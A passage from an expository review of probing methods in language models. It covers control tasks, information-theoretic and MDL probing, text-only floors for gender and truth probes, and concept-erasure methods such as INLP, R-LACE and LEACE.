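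The BMW answer to the Volvo question looks like an associated error, and the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked the correct answers first in that case. This is only one example, but it suggests that reading the activations after a proposed answer may help, because the model has by then processed the question and answer together. Repeating the ranking test on associated errors alone would show whether this holds more widely.

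## What a high readout score does and does not show

A probe can score well on held-out examples without finding anything the model computed. It may have memorised which words go with which label. Or the label may be predictable from the text alone, so a classifier with no access to the model would score just as well. Researchers have developed separate checks for these two problems.

### Random labels

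The usual check for memorisation is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced for part-of-speech tagging. In that task a probe reads the activation at each word of a sentence and picks one of 45 tags, such as plural noun or past-tense verb. The control task keeps the sentences, the activations and the tags, but draws one random tag for each word in the vocabulary. Every occurrence of *dog* might count as an adverb, for example. No rule connects these labels, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and remembering its tag. The gap between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

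selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Hewitt and Liang trained probes on almost 40,000 sentences, using activations from ELMo, the recurrent network that Veeman and Basirat tested on Swedish nouns. The nonlinear probes were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
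| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probes can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so their 97.3 per cent is weaker evidence about what ELMo's activations contain. Shrinking the hidden layer made these probes more selective, but dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not.

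Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer, 97.2 per cent on its first and 96.3 per cent on an untrained network with random weights. But their selectivity was highest on the second layer, at 31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer and on the untrained network rely more on recognising individual words.

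### Why gender is easy to memorise

A word's lexical gender stays the same across sentences, while its part of speech can change. *Queen* is always feminine, but *love* is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love it". Correct gender labels therefore have the same form as a control task, with one fixed label for each word, so a probe can correctly label every word it saw in training by memorising the words.

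Suppose a researcher collects 20 sentences for each of 300 gendered words and randomly splits the 6,000 activations into training and test sets. Practically every word in the test set will also be in the training set. A probe that has memorised the 300 words will score close to 100 per cent, but it would score just as well on random labels, so its selectivity is near zero. A linear probe can usually memorise the words too, because its 4,096 weights far outnumber them. The 26 points of selectivity in the table come from a far larger vocabulary, which a linear probe cannot memorise so easily.

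Researchers can keep a probe from scoring well by memorizing words if they divide the data by word, so that *queen* is in the training set and *duchess* in the test set. The control score then drops to 50 per cent, because nothing the probe learned from random labels carries over to the test words. Kann's test nouns and An and colleagues' test first names were all new to the probe. Even so, a probe that has seen *waitress* might classify *actress* correctly from its ending alone, and a control task can't detect its use of this textual clue.

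Random labels are still a standard check, and researchers adapt them to whatever a probe might memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes that might memorise an activation's position in a chain of reasoning, so one of its controls shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. Wang and colleagues use selectivity instead of the raw score to follow 12 concepts through 19 stages of a model's training.

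### Can activations contain anything new?

Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reply that this is a false choice. They measure what an activation *R* reveals about a label *T* by their mutual information,

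I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A model computes its activations from the sentence *S*, and no computation on *S* can add information about *T*. Hence

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

If every sentence produces different activations, then someone could in principle work out the sentence from its activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information about the label the activations contain.

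Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved the assumption about different activations for transformers that read from left to right. With random starting weights and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts produce the same activation at the last token is zero. They checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no match. They also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error, using the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2 Small. So we know before fitting a probe that the activations contain a word's gender, provided the text settles it.

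Pimentel and colleagues also object to selectivity itself. The ideal way to solve a control task is to memorise the label for each word, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising, even though remembering words is a large part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probing method that scored 74 per cent on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real tags. It would be the worst probe in the comparison if judged by selectivity, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone.

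Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by the information argument, a perfect probe would measure a property of the language and reveal nothing about the model. Real probes are imperfect, and this affected the team's own results. They compared activations from BERT with fastText vectors, which ignore the sentence around a word. BERT's activations should contain at least as much information about part of speech, since they identify the word as well as its context, but the estimate for BERT was higher in only 5 of 11 languages. The lower estimates cannot be the true amounts of information. They mean that the answer was harder for the probes to extract from BERT's activations. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate for BERT was higher in all 11 languages, but by at most 12 per cent.

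So the information varies in how easily a probe can extract it, as in Alain and Bengio's lion example. Pimentel and colleagues called for a precise measure of this ease, and Voita and Titov (2020) had just proposed one in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

### Measuring the effort

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends the first batch uncompressed. Both of them train the same probe on that batch, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the current probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so good predictions make the message short. The description length is the total number of bits Alice sends.

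Without a probe, sending the gender labels of 1,000 different gendered words takes 1 bit each, or 1,000 bits. If, after the first 100 words, the probe gives the right gender a probability of 0.95 every time, each later label takes 0.074 bits, and the whole message takes 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. With random labels, the probe can't predict the label of a new word, so the message stays at about 1,000 bits even if the probe eventually memorises all the labels.

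Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with this measure, using a probe with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At the input layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. Of the 10 probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, 8 were more accurate on the random tags, but all 10 gave the real tags a shorter description length, which is the number of bits needed to send them. Voita and Titov also used a method that removes unneeded units from the probe, which at the input layer left hidden layers of 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

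A short description shows that the activations have a strong regularity, but not that the model's computation produced it. If the feminine examples in a dataset all contain *she*, a probe will learn the label quickly from almost any activations that preserve the word. Ruling out this explanation requires comparing the activations with the text itself.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The floor is the score that a simple classifier reaches from a description of the input, without the model's activations. For statements and conversations the description consists of counts of words, word pairs and short sequences of letters. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input, and the gap between them is the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is

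U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that only matches the text classifier has a U of 0, and one at the ceiling has a U of 1. Garg trains the text classifier on the same examples as the probe. The wording contains nearly all the information in the input, so the classifier's score, the floor, measures what a simple method can learn from those examples. A probe score well above the floor suggests that the model added something, either knowledge from its training or a computation on the text.

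Marks and Tegmark's truth probes are a good test because they did well on unfamiliar subjects. Garg set the ceiling at 1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, LLaMA-2 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish words | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish words | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

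For the top row, U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94. The wording of "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" doesn't help to judge a Spanish translation, so the probe's success must depend a great deal on the model.

Within the number datasets, a text classifier trained and tested on "larger than" statements scores 0.99, and one for "smaller than" scores 0.97. A weighted sum of word counts can do this by giving large numbers a high weight before *is* and a low weight after *than*. This method fails for cities, where truth depends on the pairing of city and country, and the text classifier scores 0.46. A truth probe's score of 0.99 on number comparisons alone is therefore little evidence that the activations encode truth, while the same score on cities would be much stronger evidence.

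U has no sensible meaning in the bottom two rows. The text classifier for "larger than" gets every "smaller than" statement wrong because the clue it relies on now indicates the opposite answer. The 13B probe is wrong almost as often, yet the formula would give it a positive U of 0.07. Garg compares such scores directly with the floor and with chance. The floor for negated cities is 0.35 because those statements repeat the city–country pairs of the plain ones with the answers reversed, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs does worse than guessing.

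### Places, dates and the choice of floor

A place name can also reveal where the place is. "Iowa's Dallas County" contains the name of a state, and many New York addresses contain a number or a borough. Garg counted sequences of two to four letters in the names from Gurnee and Tegmark's data, and used the counts to compute R² floors for the coordinates and dates.

| Collection | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | U, 7B | U, 70B |
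|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for a surprising amount, but at the scale of the world or the US the probes recover most of what is left. For New York, the smaller model's score is below the floor and the larger model's is within its margin of error, so these scores are not evidence that the models have a map of the city. They don't rule one out either, because a probe can fall below the floor by failing to extract what the activations contain. The ranking of the collections also changes, with songs, films and books moving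 from one of several similar results to the highest U in the table for the 70B model. Their floor may be so low because the test set contains only creators absent from the training set.

The value of U depends on what information the floor classifier may use. Garg illustrates this with Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, in which each move flips some of the opponent's discs. A linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty had an accuracy of 0.74. This is well above the floor of 0.62 from a classifier given the square's position and the move number, but below the floor of 0.80 from one that is also given who placed a disc on each square and does not compute the flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, the linear probe reached 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. Only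 the second labelling gives good evidence that a weighted sum can read the effect of the flips.

The floor also depends on how many labelled examples the classifier gets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.84 with 500 labels and 0.90 with about 5,000. A weak floor makes U too high. Setting the ceiling at 1 makes a positive U too low when the input doesn't fully determine the answer. For these reasons, Garg treats the values for published probes as approximate.

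Other recent studies show how much floors differ between concepts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026), word counts alone sorted exam-style questions into six levels of difficulty with 73 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a text classifier for flattering or over-agreeable replies came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes on a Gemma model and within 0.03 to 0.08 on a Llama model. The gap was larger for sentiment in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, at 0.83 for the text and 0.97 for a readout, probably because word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly.

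Researchers can also test probes on examples whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 such queries to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. The probes got 79 per cent of the targeted labels right, compared with about 62 per cent for three text-only classifiers.

### Reading the user's gender

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to show users what LLaMa2Chat-13B inferred about their gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. Conversations with reliable labels were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write them, including 2,400 for gender. In the prompt, they gave the imagined user's gender and told the model to make sure the conversation reflected it.

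One probe used the activations at the last token of an added sentence, "I think the gender of this user is", and the other used those at the end of the user's last message. Garg's text classifier used only the wording of the conversations.

| Attribute | Floor | Probe after the added sentence | Probe at the end of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
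| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The accuracy of 0.94 for gender is within the margin of error of the floor, as are the other scores in the same column. U is useless here because the floor is so close to perfect accuracy. The probe for education at the end of the message is only four points below the floor, yet its U is −1.17. We can't tell from these accuracies whether the model represents the user, since the text was written to reveal the answer and any method that reads it should do well.

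Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy rose in later layers. But accuracy should rise even if the probes are picking up only the text, because in the earliest layers the last token has received little information from the rest of the conversation, whether inferences about the user or traces of the words.

Garg also trained the text classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. The score for gender fell to 0.76, which Garg attributes partly to differences in the two models' writing styles. That explanation seems right for socioeconomic status, where the classifier scored 0.90, compared with 0.97 when it was trained and tested on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations. For gender, though, training on LLaMa2Chat's own conversations gave a score of only 0.77, so changing the source made almost no difference. LLaMa2Chat's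 imagined users evidently reveal their gender less plainly than GPT-3.5's do. Scoring the probes on LLaMa2Chat's conversations alone would be more informative, because the text classifier's 0.77 leaves 23 points for the probes to improve on.

The dashboard's trial with 19 real people avoids invented conversations, but guessing would also score well here. After six turns, the average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78 per cent. All the participants had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. Someone who guessed "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right at least 82 per cent of the time, although that guess requires knowing who took part. Averaged over all turns, the readings were also less accurate for women (58.6 per cent) than for men (70.4 per cent). At least one wrong reading still matched the model's behaviour. The dashboard classed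 a man as female, and he complained that the chatbot kept suggesting dresses.

A better test needs labels that the wording doesn't reveal. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a promising set-up in which a model is trained to answer as if it knew the user's gender but never to disclose it. The model can learn the gender in training, so the user's message doesn't have to reveal it. When the message doesn't, a classifier that sees only the message can do no better than guess.

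### From open statements to indirect cues

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, kept cues in the text but used different ones for training and testing. They trained probes on 2,500 synthetic messages in which users state their gender, race and class outright. Each message also mentions someone with different attributes, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", so the probe has to pick out the user. AUROC was above 0.98 in the three largest of the four models. That score alone means little, since a classifier that counts word pairs such as "a woman" could probably do nearly as well.

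They then applied the same probes, without refitting, to messages that gave only a first name or an occupation. The probe for Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, separated the 50 most common men's names in US census records from the 50 most common women's with an AUROC of 0.989. For 50 occupations, the rank correlation between the probe's readings and the actual share of women in each job was 0.87 in Qwen3 14B, 0.82 in GPT-OSS 20B and 0.79 in Magistral.

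This is much better evidence than the role-played chats provide. A probe trained on messages such as "I'm a woman" does not learn from them that *Connor* is usually a man or that most nannies are women, so the connection probably comes from the model. An and colleagues' test of their gender direction on first names has the same advantage.

However, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not report a text-only floor, and it might be higher than expected. They translated a quarter of their prompts into ten languages, including Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, in which women often describe themselves with adjectives ending in *-a*. A classifier that counts letters could learn this ending and apply it to *Maria* or *Linda*. It would be unlikely to reach 0.989, because it would tend to misclassify names like *Jennifer* and *Joshua*, but the ending could account for some of the score on names.

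A feminine reading after "I work as a nurse" could also reflect the word *nurse* rather than an inference about the user, because *nurse* leans feminine even in word vectors, where there is no user. The probes performed well when a message stated the attributes of both the user and a neighbour. An equivalent check for indirect cues would compare "I work as a nurse" with "My neighbour works as a nurse". If the reading moves towards feminine in both cases, the probe is at least partly measuring the word.

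## Whether the model uses the gender direction that a probe finds

One way to test whether a model uses the gender direction that a probe finds is to remove that direction while the model runs. If the model then starts to confuse *he* and *she*, it probably relied on the direction. The first experiments of this kind were hard to interpret because the direction that classifies gender best was a poor one to remove.

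### Removing one direction after another

Scale the probe's weights to length 1 and call the result *d*. The subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to word vectors also removes this direction from an activation:

x′ = x − (x·d)d

After we remove the probe's gender direction from the activations, the probe gives every word the same answer. But other readouts can still recover most of the gender information, as Gonen and Goldberg found with word vectors.

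In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) responded by removing more directions. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), fits a linear classifier for gender, removes its direction from every vector, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing. They tested it on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most masculine and 7,500 most feminine words, ranked by their position along the he–she direction. Before any removal, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still recover gender 85.0 per cent of the time.

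This kind of erasure applies to a dataset as a whole. After gender is erased from a set of biographies, a probe might still be able to detect it among the nurses alone. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore also used a version that fits each round's classifier to people in one randomly chosen profession.

Researchers took the number of rounds as a sign that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. Later work showed that the number depends more on the method than on gender.

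### Erasing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether BERT needs a grammatical property to predict words. They erased the property from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any erasure, it did so 94 per cent of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

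| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Words right after erasure | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
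| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe reads phrase boundaries well, but erasing that information did not harm the model's performance. Erasing part of speech harmed it a lot, and far more than removing information at random did. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage (0.085), although six properties are too few to say much about a correlation.

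The top row is hard to interpret because BERT's activations have only 768 numbers, and removing any 738 directions leaves almost nothing. For part of speech, Elazar and colleagues also gave the erased labels back to the model and retrained its last step, and accuracy recovered to 97.3 per cent. The missing labels therefore seem to account for most of the damage, though retraining alone adds a few points.

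In these tests BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it mostly had to copy it. When the researchers hid the word, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7 per cent to 56.9 per cent, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2 per cent. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to work out a word from context.

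### A direction chosen by an adversary

INLP removes whatever the current classifier relies on. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) instead looked for the direction whose removal makes gender hardest for the next classifier to predict. Their method, R-LACE, is a two-player game in which one player trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations after a direction is removed, and the other adjusts that direction to maximize the classifier's loss.

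They tested both methods on BERT activations for short biographies, with gender and profession as labels.

| Removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| One INLP direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 100 INLP directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| One R-LACE direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5 per cent accuracy. Removing one well-chosen direction thus eliminated all the gender information that a linear classifier could use. Removing 100 of the classifiers' own directions had the same effect but also lowered accuracy on professions by seven points. The results were similar on GloVe vectors, where removing up to ten principal components of the word-pair differences, as in the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, hardly affected gender accuracy.

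In 2022 Fabien Roger compared two gender directions in the 48-layer version of GPT-2, one from an ordinary linear classifier and one from R-LACE. Roger removed each direction from the activations between layers 23 and 24, using sentences about men and women. Removing the ordinary classifier's direction lowered the accuracy of a newly fitted classifier only from 95 to 90 per cent and barely changed the model's output. Removing the R-LACE direction lowered accuracy to about 50 per cent, and the model sometimes wrote "she" where "he" was more appropriate. Yet the two directions were only about 53 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.6). Roger found the same pattern for the political left and right.

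There were only three completions for each prompt. After one prompt about a man named Ezra, the unaltered model used "he" in all three. It used "he" in two when the R-LACE direction was removed, and in none when the activation was flipped to the other side of that direction. In a smaller model, GPT-Neo-125M, changing the activation along the R-LACE direction impaired the output on every topic, so a large effect on the output isn't enough to establish that a direction is about gender.

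The classifier finds the direction that separates the genders most cleanly, while R-LACE finds the direction along which they differ most. Roger first reported the reverse because the titles of two plots had been swapped. Correcting the error resolved most of the puzzle, since the reversed result implied that the model didn't use the largest differences in its own activations.

### Why removing the classifier's direction leaves so much behind

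The earlier two-number example comparing readouts has the same structure. Feminine words average (1, 3) and masculine words average (−1, −3), with a variance of 0.1 on the first number and 9 on the second. The classifier's weights are about (20, 0.67), so its direction lies almost entirely along the first number. Removing that direction erases the first number and leaves the second nearly unchanged. But the second number also differs by gender. Its two averages are 6 apart, with a standard deviation of 3, so a new classifier can use it and still be right about 84 per cent of the time.

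The difference of means points along (2, 6). Remove that, and both class averages land on the same point, (0, 0).

| Direction removed | Accuracy of a new linear readout | Average squared change to a word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.95% | 0 |
| Classifier's weights, (20, 0.67) | 84% | 1.3 |
| Difference of means, (2, 6) | 50% | 18.1 |

A classifier can predict gender from one reliable number in the activation, but erasing gender means removing it everywhere it can be read, including from noisy numbers. INLP would also erase gender in the example, but its second round would remove the only dimension left, and with it everything else the activation contained.

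This also explains Roger's result for the output. Losing the first number would have little effect on a later layer that reads the second. A small change in the output after removing a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use gender, or even that it doesn't use that direction, because the remaining information may be enough. A large change also calls for caution. Removing the difference of means changes the activation far more, as the last column shows, and a bigger disturbance may alter the output for reasons unrelated to gender. The random-direction control in *Amnesic Probing* accounts for the number of directions removed, but not for how much of the activation lies along them.

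Roger took the explanation from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), which compares INLP with removing the difference of means. The paper points out that a support vector machine, the classifier in the original INLP experiments, chooses its boundary using only the points nearest to it. On GloVe vectors, removing the difference of means brought gender accuracy down to 50.6 per cent in one step, while INLP needed 14 rounds to get as low. A small neural network could still recover gender 81.6 per cent of the time after the difference of means was removed, slightly less than the 85.0 per cent after 35 rounds of INLP.

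Removing the difference of means in a single step also changed the word vectors less than INLP did. Haghighatkhah and colleagues looked at the three nearest neighbours of each of 40 random words, and the single step changed 8 of the 120 neighbours, compared with 43 for INLP. INLP raised the correlation between the vectors and human judgments of word similarity from 0.373 to 0.489, but this gain had little to do with gender. Most of it came once a linear classifier could barely read gender any more, and removing the difference of means and then 34 random directions raised the correlation nearly as much, to 0.478 on average.

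Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found that a probe gave some weight to other features even in a setting designed to favour learning only the concept's own. This can happen when an unrelated feature shares noise with a gendered one, because subtracting the unrelated feature makes the gendered one easier to read. Removing the probe's direction then also removes part of the unrelated feature, and repeated rounds remove more of it. A drop in the model's performance could therefore come from losing gender information or from losing the unrelated feature.

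### Equal averages

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear predictor can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average activation.

A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several scores is never higher than the average of their losses. The losses that logistic regression and support vector machines minimise are both of this kind. One half of the proof is short:

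1. Take any linear readout and replace each word's score with the average score of its class. Because the loss is convex, the average loss can't go up.
2. The average score of a class is w·μ + b, where μ is the average activation of that class. If all classes have the same μ, every word now has the same score.
3. Giving every word the same score is a constant guess, so the original readout was no better than the best constant guess.

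Conversely, if the averages differ, a readout with a small weight along the difference has a slightly lower logistic regression loss than any constant readout.

The theorem concerns average loss, not accuracy or ranking. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank one group above the other, as measured by AUROC, when their averages are equal. For example, suppose every masculine word scores 0, nine feminine words in ten score 1, and the tenth scores −9. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gains nothing from the score. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 per cent of the words correctly if the genders are equally common, and the AUROC is 0.9. Real activations are rarely so lopsided, though Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that a few outliers can pull an average away from most of its class.

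Removing the difference of means is enough to make the averages equal, but it usually changes the activations more than necessary. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) finds the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, among all methods that multiply the activation by a fixed matrix and add a constant. In the two-number example its formula reduces to

x′ = x − t·(1, 3), with t = (10x₁ + x₂/3) / 11

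Here *t* is the classifier's score, rescaled to give 1 for the average feminine word and −1 for the average masculine one. LEACE uses the classifier's weights to measure how feminine a word is, then moves the word's activation along the difference of means. Both class averages still end up at (0, 0), but the average squared change is 10.9 instead of 18.1.

On the BERT biographies, LEACE reduced a linear gender classifier to chance accuracy. The gap between how well a profession classifier recognised women and men in the same job fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy dropped only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. When the researchers refitted the profession classifier to the altered activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. This is probably partly because LEACE makes the average activations for women and men equal over all the biographies, which does not guarantee that they are equal among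 surgeons or among nurses.

Belrose and colleagues also repeated amnesic probing for part of speech at each layer of BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing part of speech, and the results suggested that BERT relied on it most at layer 6. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Removing them did little harm before layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11. The layer where BERT seemed to rely on part of speech most therefore depended on the erasure method.

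The choice of erasure method also affects how much a model appears to depend on a concept. The researchers erased part of speech at every layer of several language models, fitting each layer's eraser to activations that earlier erasures had already altered. They scored the models by the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. LLaMA-7B's score rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an older method that also equalises the averages but ignores correlations between features. Removing random directions had no measurable effect. Together, these results indicate that the model relies on part of speech, but the older method alone would have greatly overstated how much.

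Equalising the averages of the classes does not stop a nonlinear readout, and the later layers of a transformer are nonlinear. Some methods therefore equalise the scatter of the classes too. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested several of these methods and found that they all backfired in some settings, while LEACE reliably made features harder for a network to learn.

### Swapping *her* and *his*

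Erasure reveals what a model can do without a direction. Roger's next method tests whether the direction can carry gender from one sentence to another by itself. Roger called it causal direction extraction and applied it mainly to GPT-J. It needs pairs of sentences that differ only in gender, such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is". Run both through the model and stop after the same layer. Then keep the activation of the *his* sentence, except for its position along *d*, which comes from the *her* sentence:

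x_swap = x_his + (x_her·d − x_his·d)d

If *d* carries everything the model knows about gender at that point, the model should now continue as it would after the *her* sentence. The method searches for the *d* that comes closest to this, by gradient descent on

KL(P_her ‖ P_swap) + KL(P_swap ‖ P_her)

summed over all pairs. P_her and P_swap are the probabilities of every possible next token after the ordinary *her* sentence and after the swap. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the sum of P·log(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero only if P and Q are the same. It is not symmetric, which is why Roger added both versions. The KL(P_her ‖ P_swap) term grows when the swap makes likely words improbable, and the other grows when it makes unlikely words probable.

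Since the method selects *d* for its effect on the output, success on the training pairs proves little. The training sentences all had the form "She took", to be continued with *her*, or "He took", to be continued with *his*. Roger then tested the directions on harder sentences:

- a favourite colour, where the model should switch between *pink* and *blue*
- a person called Arden who loves to dance or to fight, where it should switch between *she* and *he*
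- sentences in French

An ordinary probe's direction failed on these tests. It did almost as badly as the difference between the output weights for *she* and *he*, which requires no fitting. The R-LACE direction worked on the harder English sentences and partly in French. Causal direction extraction did slightly better than R-LACE overall and transferred well to French.

The French result is the most informative, because a direction that merely swapped the English tokens *her* and *his* would be unlikely to affect French sentences. The new method's lead over R-LACE is less certain. R-LACE gave different directions on different runs, and Roger couldn't repeat it often because it took hours, compared with about 15 minutes for the new method.

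The swapping test can't show whether a direction carries more than gender, because a direction that carried information about the whole sentence would also pass perfectly. Roger therefore checked the gender direction on two unrelated subjects and also tried to find directions for those subjects.

For American politics, each pair had a Republican sentence, such as "A state which is Republican is said to be", to be completed with *red*, and a Democratic version to be completed with *blue*. The method did not work well here, and the resulting direction also disturbed the gender tests. The problem may be the data, since there were only a third as many examples as for gender, or GPT-J may have no single direction for party.

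For false facts, each prompt gave five statements, either all true or all false (such as "the capital of France is London"), and left the end of a sixth for the model to fill in. The method had some success in GPT-J, with only minor side effects, and less success in GPT-2. But the direction may represent something like "this prompt is full of errors" rather than the truth of a single statement.

Roger later became less enthusiastic about the method, partly because it did much worse when the pairs came from ordinary web text with the names and pronouns automatically swapped. Erasing the difference of means, including with LEACE, still worked reasonably well on those pairs. Removing the gender direction also did not consistently reduce bias on standard tests. An earlier attempt to find a direction without matched pairs never found one as good as the direction from the pairs. The French transfer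 is still evidence that GPT-J uses a gender direction, but the evidence comes from a narrow set of hand-written sentences.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that swapping along a direction can change the output as intended even if the model never uses that direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs with gender, but no later part of the model reads it. A later part reads the second and would make the model write *she* if this number were high, but it stays near zero for both genders in ordinary text. A *her* sentence has the activation (1, 0), and a *his* sentence has (−1, 0).

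Suppose we now swap along the diagonal, where both numbers count equally. The *her* sentence lies at 0.71 on this direction and the *his* sentence at −0.71. Moving the *his* sentence up to 0.71 adds 1 to each number, which gives (0, 1). The second number is now high, so the model writes *she*. The swap has turned a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the model's output, into a change in the second that ordinary text never produces. Makelov and colleagues call the first number disconnected and the second dormant.

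They found real cases in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a shop, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the text stops just before naming that person. The model should answer *Mary*. The researchers looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, so that a swap would make the model answer *John*. They searched at layer 8, in both the hidden units of the feed-forward network and the residual stream. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

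| What they swapped | Feed-forward units | Residual stream |
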